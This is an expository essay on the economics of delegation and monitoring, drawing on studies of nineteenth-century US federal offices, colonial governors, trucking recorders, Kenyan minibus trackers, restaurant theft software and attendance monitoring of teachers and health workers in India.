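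Paying an agent for results increases his real authority, because he searches harder and the principal has less reason to check him. Aghion and Tirole cite the historian Alfred Chandler's observations of General Electric in the 1980s. Headquarters ran mature businesses through strict budgets and bonuses and gave them little other attention, but it was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good financial incentives were harder to design. Prendergast's construction firm instead gave more freedom to the manager in the less familiar country, though it could at least measure his profit.

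Delegation encourages initiative only if the agent expects to keep the authority. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and delegation within a firm is only informal. Anything that makes overruling slow or difficult helps the principal keep her promise to delegate. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal may benefit from supervising more agents than she can properly attend to, because each agent then expects less interference. Urgency has a similar effect, because she has no time to investigate before approving a decision.

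In the age of sail, distance kept a merchant from overruling his representative, because the pepper was already in the hold by the time a countermanding letter arrived. Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement in which the agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost, so she intervenes only when a great deal is at stake. A telegraph lowers that cost. The merchant can now prevent a disastrous purchase, but he will also be tempted to correct small ones, and a representative who expects this has less reason to study the market. A merchant who employs many representatives over many years can still build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. A merchant with only a single voyage has no such reputation to protect, so his representative has little reason to believe a promise not to interfere.

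## How railways, the telegraph and on-board computers moved authority

A telegraph makes it easier for a merchant to overrule his representative, while an inspector who can reach the port quickly gives him less reason to. Most inventions that speed up travel or communication do some of both, so theory alone cannot show who gains authority from them. The nineteenth-century United States is a good place to look for evidence because railways shortened the journey from Washington to some counties decades before others, and the federal government printed a list of its employees every two years. Economists can use these lists to see where the government placed its agents and what jobs it gave them.

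### How Washington supervised distant offices

Supervision outside the capital was slow. Land Office inspectors typically visited each local branch only once a year, which gave dishonest officials plenty of time to hide what they had done. The collector of customs at New York from 1829 to 1838 took an estimated $1 million or more through embezzlement and bribes. From the 1840s the Treasury sent special agents to examine the custom houses, and in 1851 it appointed eight district appraisers to inspect customs offices, investigate misconduct and report to Washington. Mastrorocco and Teso calculate that, with the railways of 1850, the appraiser of a typical district needed about 148 hours of uninterrupted travel to visit all his offices and report back. In the two most remote districts the trip took 440 hours, or more than 18 days. The railways of 1890 would have cut these times by about half.

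Department heads therefore tried to appoint people they could trust. In 1837 the First Comptroller wrote that the only complete protection against embezzlement lay in the heart and conscience of the official who handled the money. Politicians and officials in the field asked friends and members of Congress to suggest candidates. When the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne became surveyor of customs at Salem in 1846, he asked the Treasury to replace two inspectors he considered incompetent, and suggested two men he described as capable and as firm friends of the administration.

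Mastrorocco and Teso call this way of running a state patrimonial, meaning that leaders appoint people for their personal loyalty and dismiss them at will. Like the trading companies, the government could grow only as fast as its leaders found people they trusted. It also lost experienced staff whenever the leaders changed, because new leaders wanted their own loyalists. When the presidency changed parties in 1861, 72 per cent of federal employees left. By the 1897 change, the share had fallen to 35 per cent.

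### Separating supervision from economic growth

Mastrorocco and Teso published their study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, after a 2023 working paper. They digitised every issue of the government's personnel list, the *Official Register*, from 1817 to 1905, a total of 15,801 pages, and traced the careers of about 304,000 people from one issue to the next. They left out the army, the courts and the Post Office, which was very large and published less about its staff. About 15 per cent of counties had a federal presence in 1859, meaning at least one civilian employee outside the Post Office. That share had hardly changed since 1817, but it rose to 61 per cent by 1905.

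For each decade they estimated the fastest journey from Washington to the centre of every county by stagecoach, water and rail. They assumed that stagecoaches always went at 7.5 miles an hour, while trains sped up from 13 miles an hour in 1830 to 37 in 1900. On these assumptions the average journey was about 45 per cent shorter in 1860 than in 1820, and about 70 per cent shorter by 1900.

Comparing well-connected counties with remote ones would be misleading, because railway companies built lines where they expected business, and a growing county also gives a government more to tax. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore followed each county over time and held several things constant, including the amount of track in the county and its market access, a measure of how cheaply it could trade with all the others, with more weight on the populous ones. The remaining differences come from changes to distant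 lines that brought a county closer to Washington without making it a better place to trade.

For example, neither Medina County nor Adams County in Ohio gained any track between 1840 and 1860, and their market access rose by almost the same amount. But in the 1840s the journey to Washington shortened by 20 per cent from Medina and only 4 per cent from Adams. In the 1850s it shortened by 33 per cent from Medina and 48 per cent from Adams. If supervision from the capital matters, the government should have become more likely to open an office in Medina in the 1840s and in Adams in the 1850s.

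Washington could also have mattered as a market, since it is close to Baltimore. To check this, Mastrorocco and Teso repeated the analysis with travel times to eight other cities, including New York, Chicago and New Orleans. Faster travel to any of these cities did not affect whether a county had a federal presence. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because an economic boom that the other controls had missed would probably also have shown up in the results for New York or Chicago.

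### What changed when the journey became shorter

When Mastrorocco and Teso controlled for local track and market access, the estimated effect of travel time on federal presence fell by almost half, so much of the raw association came from economic growth. The table gives their published estimates with the full set of controls. Each is the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation fall in travel time, or a journey 56 to 60 per cent shorter.

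| Outcome in a county | Average | Change with a shorter journey |
|---|---|---|
| Any federal employee | 31% | +10 points |
| A bureau that collects taxes | 20% | +22 points |
| At least one manager, for a given number of staff | 32% | +12 points |
| Managers and clerks who leave within two years | 61% | −10 points |
| Staff who share a surname with a colleague in the same office | 4% | −4 points |
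| Southern-born staff, after the Civil War began | 26% | +14 points |

If travel times had stayed as they were in 1820, about 404 fewer counties would have had a federal presence at the start of the twentieth century. This difference of 14.5 percentage points is a little under a third of the rise since 1859, so most of the expansion had other causes. The Civil War left debts to repay, and industry gave the government more to tax.

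Faster travel led to more managers and clerks, whose work is hard to judge from outside, but had no clear effect on the number of labourers or of skilled workers such as engineers, who were commonly paid by the day or by the job. Faster travel also led to more tax offices, where Washington had to rely on local officials' valuations, but not to more offices of the War, Navy or Interior departments. One would expect this pattern if the railway helped mainly by making dishonesty and idleness easier to catch.

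Among counties with the same number of federal staff, those with shorter travel times to Washington were more likely to have a local manager. Garicano's model of problem-solving, which assumes that nobody cheats, predicts the opposite, because officials in the capital would settle more of the hard cases themselves. Mastrorocco and Teso conclude that faster travel in this period helped more with supervising local officials than with advising them, though they accept that it probably helped with both.

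In their 2023 working paper, Mastrorocco and Teso reported that a one-standard-deviation fall in travel time raised the chance of having a local manager by about 0.35 standard deviations and lowered staff turnover by about 0.15. The published version adds controls and still finds that shorter travel times made a local manager more likely, but the effect is closer to 0.26 standard deviations, so the earlier estimate was too high. It finds a clear fall in turnover only among managers and clerks.

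Local managers also did not necessarily have authority. The study identifies them by job titles such as chief clerk or head of a local office, and does not record which decisions they could take without asking Washington. A new chief clerk might have taken over decisions that Washington used to make, or he might have been there to watch the other clerks on Washington's behalf. He would count as a local manager in either case, but only the first is delegation in the theory's sense.

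### Less reliance on trust

If inspection can replace personal trust, a government that can inspect more easily should be more willing to employ people it does not trust. The Civil War made it possible to test this. Before the war, the federal government employed about 0.1 people born in the future Confederate states for every 1,000 inhabitants of those states, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 for the rest of the country. The gap widened from 0.1 in 1859 to about 0.4 in 1869 and stayed there for decades, while federal employment grew in both groups. Mastrorocco and Teso interpret the wider gap as lasting distrust of Southerners.

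The gap was smaller where Washington could supervise more easily. After the war began, a one-standard-deviation fall in travel time was associated with a 14-percentage-point rise in the Southern-born share of a county's federal staff. There was no such relationship before 1861, so the railways were not simply carrying Southerners to new jobs throughout the century. The estimate in the working paper was about twice as large.

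This result is more open to other explanations than the one on federal presence. The controls account for battles and the damage done by General Sherman's army, but not for a separate trend across the South. If Southern counties got better railways in the same years that their politicians regained influence in Washington, some of the extra Southern appointments may have been political favours. The surname evidence has a similar weakness, because two clerks called Smith may be unrelated and cousins often have different surnames. The estimate in the table controls for the number of federal staff in each county, but not for how common their surnames were.

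Turnover could also have fallen because politicians had less need to reward supporters with jobs. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced appointment on merit, at first for only a small share of posts. But a national reform affects near and distant counties in the same year, so it would not by itself explain why turnover was lower where the journey to Washington was shorter.

### The telegraph in the same federal offices

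The first American telegraph line opened between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, and by the early 1850s the network reached all the major towns. In the working paper, Mastrorocco and Teso used data on which places had joined the network in each year up to 1852. New telegraph stations did not make a county more likely to have a federal presence. But where the government was already present, counties with more stations had more clerks, were more likely to have a manager and lost fewer staff.

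These effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in telegraph stations, or roughly half a station, raised the chance of having a manager by about 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 43 per cent, and lowered turnover by about 2.6 points, from an average of 52 per cent.

The telegraph results are also harder to interpret than the railway results. A distant railway can shorten a county's trip to Washington more than its trip to Chicago, but a telegraph station connects a town to every other station at the same speed. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore could not separate the effect of better contact with the capital from the effect of better contact with everyone, and they call the evidence suggestive. Counties that later got the telegraph had not been gaining federal offices faster than other counties in the decade before it arrived, which supports the evidence. In the published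 article, Mastrorocco and Teso base their argument on the railway results.

The telegraph result is still surprising, because a telegraph carries messages and does not observe anyone. One possible explanation is that the Treasury already had special agents visiting the custom houses, and the telegraph shortened the detection lag by bringing their findings to Washington sooner. Another is that officials with a telegraph had more messages to handle, and needed clerks and a chief clerk to do it. The data cannot distinguish between the two.

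### Cables, governors and generals

The Anglo-Zulu War shows how much freedom a British colonial governor could have without a telegraph. Sir Bartle Frere became high commissioner in southern Africa in 1877, with orders to unite its colonies and states in a confederation. He saw the independent Zulu kingdom as a threat to the plan. The cabinet in London faced a war in Afghanistan and wanted him to avoid another one. On 11 December 1878 Frere's officials delivered an ultimatum that gave the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, thirty days to dismantle his military system. British troops invaded on 11 January 1879. Eleven days later a Zulu army destroyed a large British force at Isandlwana.

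No cable reached South Africa yet, so steamers carried urgent messages to islands in the Atlantic that had a telegraph line to London. News of Isandlwana took twenty days and arrived on 11 February. At that speed, London could have heard about the ultimatum on 31 December at the earliest, and an order to withdraw it would have reached Frere's officials around 20 January, nine days after the invasion. Frere could therefore invade before London could stop him, without hiding anything.

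The government in London knew what Frere wanted and suspected what he would do. In November 1878 the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, told the prime minister that the war might already have begun, and that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph and did not know whether he could with one. His doubt was reasonable, because although a cable would have let the cabinet forbid the invasion in time, Frere had already disregarded its wishes, and the penalty for doing so was mild. The government censured him in March 1879 but left him in office at the Cape, and the next government recalled him in 1880. The cable from London reached Durban at the end of 1879, after the war had ended.

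Where a telegraph line existed, governments could make such decisions themselves. In September 1898 a small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand met a much larger force under the British general Herbert Kitchener at Fashoda on the upper Nile, which both countries claimed. The two officers left the dispute to their governments, and the French cabinet eventually ordered Marchand to withdraw. Kitchener could report by telegraph through Egypt, but Marchand had no line of his own, so the French ministers first heard about the meeting from the British and had to start with their account of it. Kitchener described the French as desperately short of supplies, which Marchand denied when he learned of it.

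These two famous crises provide little evidence about how governors and diplomats handled routine business. Hill's study of governors' salaries covers many more colonies, but it measures what governors earned, not what they decided. The crises do suggest why the telegraph might take authority from a governor but leave it with a customs collector. A cabinet will find time for one large decision, such as whether to go to war, but no minister could value a collector's cargoes by telegraph every day. Faster messages should therefore move authority most where decisions are few, important and able to wait for a reply.

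### Truck drivers and trip recorders

Railways carried inspectors, letters and orders together, so the effects of each are hard to separate. American trucking companies, by contrast, could buy a device that recorded a driver's conduct but did not let them send him messages. On-board computers came in two forms in the late 1980s. A trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992, stored the truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use and when the engine was on. The company read the data after the driver returned. A system costing $3,000 to $4,000 also sent the truck's position to the company during the trip and let the dispatcher and driver exchange short messages.

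Before on-board computers, a trucking company knew whether its driver had arrived on time but not how he had driven. A driver might speed for several hours, which used more fuel and wore out the truck faster, and spend the time he saved with friends. One solution was to use drivers who owned their trucks. An owner is the residual claimant on his truck's value, so he pays for the damage himself and has good reason to drive carefully.

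Ownership also gave the driver authority. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), explain that by industry convention a truck's owner has the final say over where it goes. After a delivery far from home, the dispatcher tries to find a load for the return trip. An employed driver who refuses it may have to quit and find his own way back. A driver who owns the truck can refuse and drive away, so the dispatcher has to bargain with him. Owners may also spend time looking for other loads to strengthen their bargaining position.

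A recorder can change whether a company should employ a driver or hire an owner. Suppose careless driving by an employed driver costs the company $20 on a short trip and $60 on a long one, because a long trip gives him more chance to speed and rest. Bargaining with an owner costs $40 on either trip. The company should employ a driver for the short trip and hire an owner for the long one. If a recorder costs $5 a trip and prevents three-quarters of the loss from careless driving, an employed driver on the long trip costs $20, made up of $15 in remaining losses and $5 for the recorder. The company should then employ drivers for both trips.

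Baker and Hubbard found this pattern in census surveys of trucks from 1987 and 1992. Drivers were more likely to own their trucks on longer hauls and when the work needed a specialised trailer, such as one for logs. Return loads for such trailers are rare, which leaves little to bargain over. As on-board computers spread, driver ownership declined, most of all on long hauls.

Companies chose which trucks to equip, so some of the association may run the other way, because a company that has already decided to employ its own drivers has more use for a recorder. Fuel data make it more likely that the recorders themselves had an effect. Trucks with on-board computers used less fuel per mile, and the difference was larger for employed drivers than for drivers who owned their trucks. Owners already paid for their own fuel and wear, so monitoring had less room to improve how they drove.

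Better monitoring therefore reduced the driver's authority in this case. The company had let drivers decide about return loads only because that right came with owning the truck, and it had wanted them to own their trucks because it could not see how they drove. Once a device could record their driving, the company could protect its trucks without giving up control of them.

### Who controls the truck's schedule

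The same devices also affected which firm controlled a truck. A company with goods to move, called a shipper, can send them in its own trucks or hire an independent carrier. A shipper that owns the truck can make it wait at the loading dock, but one that hires a carrier has to negotiate, because no contract can cover every reason for a delay.

*Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) compared shippers' own fleets with for-hire carriers, using the surveys of 1987, 1992 and 1997. Shippers' own fleets are better suited to jobs in which the driver also unloads, sorts and stores the goods. These jobs are hard to supervise. A driver making several deliveries may handle up to 40,000 pounds of cargo in a day, and he can take longer over the heavy work and then speed between stops to catch up. His arrival times alone would not reveal this, but a recorder would show how fast he drove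 and when.

Independent carriers are better at keeping trucks full. They serve many shippers, so they gain more from knowing who needs a load moved between two cities. To arrange the next load, they need to know when a truck will be free. Dispatchers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but that one involving a lot of service could fall anywhere in a two- to three-hour window. Live positions and messages make it easier to plan the next trip, which helps the firms that do the most planning.

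Baker and Hubbard therefore expected the recording features to favour shippers' own fleets and the positioning and messaging features to favour independent carriers. The surveys supported both predictions. Recording made demanding jobs cheaper to supervise, which suited the shippers, and live dispatch added to the carriers' existing advantage. Baker and Hubbard leave open whether this would hold in other industries.

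The two studies use "authority" in a narrow sense, to mean the right to decide a truck's schedule when the contract does not. The truck's owner holds that right. An employed driver still chooses when to brake or change lanes, and a driver in a shipper's fleet may have a more varied job than one who only drives. With a recorder in the truck, a driver can therefore lose the right to refuse a load even as it becomes safer to give him more tasks.

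### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what each principal relied on before the new technology arrived. The federal government had relied on a small number of loyal appointees, and in many places where it could not find one, it had no office. Once supervision became easier, it could employ people it trusted less and put managers in more places. Trucking companies had relied on drivers owning their trucks, which also gave the drivers control over them, and easier supervision let the companies take that control back. In both cases monitoring replaced an older safeguard, and where authority moved depended on who had held it under that safeguard.

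The rule in the earlier pepper example, that better observation of the agent favours delegation, therefore holds only if the principal's other arrangements stay the same. The example compares a merchant who decides for himself with one who lets an agent of known bias decide. It leaves out a merchant who has already given the agent a share of the business to keep him honest, and who might prefer to buy that share back once he can watch the agent.

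In a study of manufacturers by Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, planning software was associated with more autonomy for plant managers and communication networks with less. Firms that trust their managers might also buy different software, so the researchers looked at influences on adoption that were unrelated to trust. They used a firm's distance from the place where the planning software originated, and differences in telecommunications costs caused by regulation for networks. The results held up under this test, and they fit the cases of Frere and Fashoda well, since a cable to a governor is a communication network and a cabinet used it to give orders.

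The reasoning of Bloom and colleagues fits the railway study less well. Railways speed up letters as well as inspectors, and by that reasoning faster letters should have moved decisions to Washington. If both effects were present, supervision must have mattered more for federal managers. That is plausible for tax offices, where the temptation to cheat was large and probably few questions needed an answer from the capital. A modern factory is closer to the opposite case, because its manager has less opportunity to steal and more technical problems to refer upwards. Modern firms do respond to travel time somewhat as the federal government did. Mastrorocco and Teso cite Xavier Giroud (2013), who found that companies invested more in a plant when the journey from headquarters became shorter, although more investment does not necessarily mean that the plant's manager had more say over how to spend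 it.

The American telegraph result remains difficult to reconcile with the study of manufacturers. Both concern technology that carries messages, but the telegraph study found slightly more local managers and the manufacturing study found less autonomy. The simplest explanation is that Mastrorocco and Teso counted managers, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured how much plant managers could decide. A government could use the telegraph to send more instructions and still need more managers to carry them out. Letters between Washington and the custom houses might settle the question, if enough survive to show which matters collectors referred to the capital before and after the telegraph arrived.

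## What trackers, cameras and phones do to agents' conduct

Railway and trucking companies adopted new technology where it suited them, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Economists have since found employers and governments willing to randomly assign who gets a device or who sees its data. Any later difference in conduct between the groups is then due to the device or the data, apart from chance variation.

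The results range from a near halving of teachers' absence to no lasting effect. Most of the devices recorded what they were supposed to, and their effects depended mainly on what happened to the data. A device changes conduct when the data reach someone with authority over the agent, that person wants to act on them, and the agent expects to gain or lose as a result.

The deterrence condition already implies this, because p, the chance of punishment, depends both on detection and on whether anyone punishes the absences detected. Suppose a clinic's paper register reveals one unauthorised absence in five, and the district health officer docks pay for half of those, so p is 10 per cent. A fingerprint reader then reveals every absence. If the officer, who now has five times as many cases, docks pay for only one in twenty, p falls to 5 per cent, and staff have less reason to come to work than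 before.

The economist Erin Kelley, writing for the World Bank, says employers might fail to benefit from such data because managers may not know how to use it, or because weak legal institutions may prevent them from credibly threatening punishment.

### Tracking devices in Nairobi minibuses

Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, studied employers with a strong interest in using monitoring data, the owners of Kenya's matatus. These privately owned minibuses carry most of the country's commuters. The owner hires a driver by the day and sets a revenue target, which averaged about $31 in the study. The driver hands over the fares up to the target and keeps the rest, which makes him the residual claimant on the fares. If he falls short, he may not get the bus the next day. He gains by taking a rough, unlicensed road around a traffic jam, while the owner pays for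 any damage or fines.

*Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. The researchers put trackers in 255 matatus, each with an owner who managed only that one. They chose 126 owners at random to receive a phone app that showed the bus's location, its mileage and the hours its engine had been on, with alerts for speeding and hard braking. The other 129 owners got no data for six months. All the drivers knew about the tracker, but the researchers did not tell them whether the owner could see its data. Any difference between the two groups of drivers therefore had to come from what the owners did.

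Half of the owners with the app looked at it every day, and 70 per cent did so at least once a week. Among owners without the data, 40 per cent said they knew when their driver left the licensed route. The share was 45 percentage points higher among owners with the data. The app did not make owners better informed about fares, because the tracker could not count passengers.

The table gives the differences that the 2021 version reports between matatus whose owners had the data and the rest.

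| Outcome | Difference with the data |
|---|---|
| Hours on the road, sixth month | +1.5 a day (10%) |
| Distance driven | +12 km a day (10%) |
| Repair costs, sixth month | −$2 a day (46%) |
| Fares collected | About zero |
| Owner's profit, fourth and fifth months | +$4.40 a day (12%) |
| Vehicles owned after six months | +0.13, from an average of 1.22 |

Drivers also stayed about 400 metres closer to their licensed routes on average, and the trackers registered less jolting. UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024) gives similar figures from the published article. Repair costs fell by roughly 45 per cent, and profit was almost 14 per cent higher by the fourth month. The published article calls the evidence that owners bought more vehicles only suggestive.

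The owners kept the daily target but lowered it by about 5 per cent, which gave drivers less reason to take risks. Without a tracker, an owner would have gained little by accepting less money in return for gentler driving, because the driver could have taken the lower target and driven as before. The tracker let her check whether he drove more gently. It cost $125, which the extra profit would cover in less than three months, whereas commercial systems at the time cost about $600.

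Drivers earned about as much as before but had to work longer for it, in a job that already took around 14 hours a day. Using a model of the contract, Kelley and colleagues estimated that the job was worth $442 more to the driver than his next best option, and that monitoring reduced this amount by $31 while raising the value to the owner by $41. The owner's gain is close to the $45 that owners were willing to pay for the system, on average, at the end of the study. The driver's loss is less certain, because it disappears when the researchers fit the model to the observed changes in pay and profit as well as the change in the target.

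Drivers did not seem to resent the tracker. In a text-message survey six months after the study, 96 per cent of respondents preferred driving with it, and a quarter said it had improved their relationship with the owner. Four drivers in ten did not reply, and some of those who did may have wanted to please the researchers. But careful drivers had good reason to welcome monitoring. As Schönholzer explains in the UC Santa Cruz report, owners had heard of so many drivers wrecking vehicles that a conscientious driver had trouble convincing them he had done his job.

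Monitoring changed who owned the vehicles in American trucking, but it did not do so here. The owner still could not see the fares, so she needed a contract that gave the driver a reason to collect them.

### Passengers' safety

A matatu owner has only limited reason to want careful driving. Rough roads damage her bus, but passengers and pedestrians bear much of the danger from speeding, which may also bring in more fares. *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (2019), another version of the Kenyan study, found that giving owners the data did not make driving safer, but giving drivers cash incentives did. The owners had received alerts about speeding and hard braking throughout, so they did not lack information. The later versions report a fall in risk-taking, but they count driving off-road and on unlicensed routes as risk-taking, and the fall does not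 imply fewer accidents.

The same researchers, Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley, later tested an incentive scheme for safe driving in 203 Kenyan minibuses. *Safer Driving for a Price* (2026) reports that drivers reduced speeding by 29 per cent and harsh braking by 13 per cent, with little sign that they shifted their speeding to times or places that did not count. But an overall index of safety improved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gains faded quickly. The researchers conclude that lasting change would need sustained enforcement or stronger incentives.

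Monitoring can change conduct through publicity as well as money. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) installed GPS devices in 50 minibuses in Addis Ababa for *The effect of incentive structures on driver behaviour and urban road safety*. According to their policy brief, none of the drivers owned his vehicle, and each paid the owner a fixed daily fee. Publishing safety scores improved driving modestly, while financial penalties had less effect. A pilot with 50 drivers is too small to establish that publicity works better than fines, since a few unusual drivers could change the result.

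### Software that looks for theft in restaurants

A principal may already have evidence of misconduct but lack the time to find it. Restaurant tills record every sale, but a manager with thousands of entries is unlikely to notice that one waiter cancels an unusual number of drinks after customers have paid for them in cash. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) used data from 392 restaurants belonging to five American firms to study Restaurant Guard, software from the technology company NCR that searches for this kind of theft.

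Theft fell after a restaurant adopted the software, and *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that revenue rose by about 7 per cent. The published version of *Cleaning House* attributes the improvement mainly to changes in workers' behaviour and less to staff turnover. This suggests managers did not have to dismiss many waiters before the others became more careful.

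A rise of 7 per cent is probably too large to come only from waiters stealing less. One possible explanation follows from Holmström and Milgrom's model of jobs with several tasks. A waiter can raise his income by stealing or by earning tips, so when monitoring makes stealing riskier, he would put more effort into serving customers, even though nobody monitors his service.

Firms installed the software at different times in different restaurants, and the timing was not random. Pierce and colleagues compared changes in restaurants that had the software with changes in those that did not yet have it. This comparison works if the timing was unrelated to how each restaurant was already changing, which they consider plausible. If firms installed the software first where a new manager was tightening discipline, the estimated effect of the software would include the manager's effect. The software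 also searches only sales records, so it cannot find theft that leaves no trace in them, such as drinks that a waiter never enters.

### Choosing whom to monitor in Paraguay

Public agencies have longer chains of command than matatu owners do, so they must decide who gets the device and who gets the data. In 2014 Paraguay's government began giving GPS-enabled phones to its agricultural extension agents, who visit and advise farmers, and to the agents' supervisors. According to J-PAL's *Using GPS-enabled Cellphones to Monitor Agricultural Extension Agents in Paraguay*, the phones increased the share of farmers whom agents visited. The study sample had 182 agents serving about 14,560 farmers, or 80 each.

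A ministry with too few phones can hand them out by its own rule or ask local supervisors which agents should get them. Supervisors know their agents better, but they may prefer to protect friends or bother people they dislike. In *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking supervisors which agents should have priority, then assigning the phones at random and comparing how much they changed the work of agents ranked high and low. The phones changed the work of the high-ranked agents more, so the supervisors had useful knowledge and were willing to reveal it.

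How useful it is to know which agents would respond to a phone depends on how many phones the ministry has. Suppose five of ten agents would each make six more visits a month if they had a phone, and the other five would not change. With five phones, the ministry can expect 15 extra visits a month if it chooses agents at random, and 30 if it follows a supervisor who knows exactly who would respond. With ten phones, every agent gets one, so the ministry gets 30 extra visits with or without the supervisor's advice.

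The ministry could also try to predict from its own records how agents would respond to the phones. For example, if agents who live far from their farmers tend to skip visits, it could give those agents the phones without consulting anyone. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that the benefit of leaving the choice to supervisors depends heavily on how sophisticated the principal is and how widely it distributes the technology.

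### Phone calls to farmers in Telangana

A principal can also monitor agents by asking the people they are supposed to serve. In the Indian state of Telangana, local officials had to deliver nearly a billion dollars in government payments to 5.7 million farmers. For *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues told officials in randomly chosen areas that callers would ask farmers about their payments. If an official reported a payment he had not made, the farmer could then contradict him.

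Monitoring government payments by phone reduced the number of farmers who never received their money by 7.8 per cent. The effect was modest. If 20 farmers in every 100 would otherwise have missed out, about 18 still would. But the calls were cheap, and J-PAL's *Using Cell Phones to Monitor the Delivery of Government Payments to Farmers* puts the cost at 3.6 cents per additional dollar delivered. More farmers also received their payments on time.

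For comparison, Olken's road audits cost about 72 cents for each dollar of theft they prevented. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because a payment that never reaches a farmer may still be in the treasury, whereas money stolen from a road project is gone. Calling farmers to ask whether they have been paid also avoids the site visits that engineers must make to measure roads. Such calls are less useful when beneficiaries cannot judge the service or officials can punish them for complaining.

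The Telangana result shows that officials may respond to the announcement of monitoring before anyone is punished. The officials there presumably expected their superiors to see the results and care about them. That expectation could weaken if a government kept making the calls for years without acting on the answers.

### Cameras for teachers and time clocks for nurses

Two experiments in rural Rajasthan came closest to comparing the same monitoring with and without a principal who enforced it. An Indian charity recorded teachers' attendance in one and nurses' attendance in the other. It ran the schools and could change the teachers' pay, but the nurses worked for the government.

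*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied an experiment in which a charity used cameras to record teachers' attendance every day and replaced their fixed salary with pay based on the days they worked. The researchers checked attendance separately through unannounced visits. *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that teachers were absent 42 per cent of the time in the comparison schools and 22 per cent in the schools with cameras. Pupils in the schools with cameras therefore had about a third more days with a teacher.

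When the researchers found a school open, its teacher was as likely to be teaching whether or not the school had a camera, and about as many pupils were present. Teachers therefore did not seem to be coming in only for the photographs. After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras, and their pupils were 40 per cent more likely to gain admission to regular schools.

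Duflo and colleagues changed their paper's title from *Monitoring Works* to *Incentives Work* between the two versions. Because the cameras and the new pay arrived together, a simple comparison of schools cannot show which of them mattered. Their effects can be separated because pay did not rise evenly with each day worked. For example, if a teacher earns a flat £10 for working up to ten days in a month and £1 for each further day, and she has worked only three days with five left, she earns nothing more by coming in, although the camera would still record her absence. A teacher who responds to the camera will attend anyway, while one who responds to money will stay at home until the new month begins. Using a model of teachers' daily choices, Duflo and colleagues found that teachers responded strongly to the financial incentives.

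*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes a scheme for nurses that the charity ran with the district health administration. The charity used time clocks to record when nurses were present at government health posts, and the government was to punish those with the worst attendance. At first it did, and attendance improved sharply. Within months, however, the local health administration was letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which they did not have to attend. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme no longer had any effect.

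Officials can get around an accurate attendance record without altering it. Suppose a time clock records a nurse's attendance, and she loses pay if she attends on fewer than half of the twenty working days in a month. She comes in on only six days, so she should lose pay. But if her supervisor excuses eight of her absences, only twelve days count, and her six days are enough for her to keep her pay.

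J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors with any discretion over incentives quickly undermine them, and notes that nurses' attendance was a low priority for the local administration. But without that discretion, a nurse could be penalized for missing a day at the health post to visit a patient at home, because a time clock cannot distinguish this from a day off. Teachers do nearly all their work at the school, so the charity could apply a fixed formula to them with fewer mistakes.

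Nurses did not see more patients even while they were attending more. Health posts averaged between 0.46 and 0.9 patients at any given time, compared with two or three in an earlier survey. Perhaps people had given up on the posts and needed more time to trust them again, or perhaps they preferred private clinics regardless of who was on duty.

### Fingerprint readers in Karnataka's clinics

The health department of Karnataka, in southern India, designed an attendance system before any researchers were involved. *Deal with the Devil* (Hanna and Dhaliwal 2014) reports that staff at its primary health centres were present only 43 per cent of the time, and doctors 36 per cent. The government wanted to enforce the leave rules already in their contracts. According to J-PAL, 140 randomly chosen centres, out of 322 in five districts, got a fingerprint reader attached to a mobile phone. Staff pressed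 a thumb to it at the start and end of each day. The other 182 kept their paper registers.

Dhaliwal and Hanna (2016), in *The devil is in the details*, found that staff presence rose by 15 per cent. From a base of 43 per cent, this is a gain of about six percentage points, which leaves about half the staff absent at any time. The gain was mainly among lower-level staff, and doctors' attendance did not improve. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* reports that the government had accurate attendance data in real time but could not enforce the incentives and penalties it had planned. The government later ended the programme, a decision that J-PAL says saved taxpayers millions of dollars.

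The difference between doctors and other staff fits the deterrence condition. A doctor who loses a government post can probably find other work more easily than a junior health worker can, and the government will have more trouble replacing her. The government therefore has less to threaten her with and more reason to overlook her absences, as the Hudson's Bay Company did with George Geyer. Dhaliwal, Hanna and Toole say the results show the limits of monitoring when a government cannot fully implement it. The results do not show how doctors would have responded if the government had imposed the penalties.

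The programme still seemed to benefit patients in some ways. In *Deal with the Devil*, Dhaliwal and Hanna report that doctors delivered 16 per cent more babies in the areas with fingerprint readers, and that the chance of a baby weighing less than 2,500 grams fell by 26 per cent. But women in these areas also shifted from the monitored centres to private hospitals and larger public ones, which had no fingerprint readers, to give birth. Doctors' attendance at the monitored centres had not risen, so the increase in deliveries by doctors may have come partly from this shift. Lower-level staff, who came to work more often, may have given better care during pregnancy, but this would not explain why women went elsewhere to give birth.

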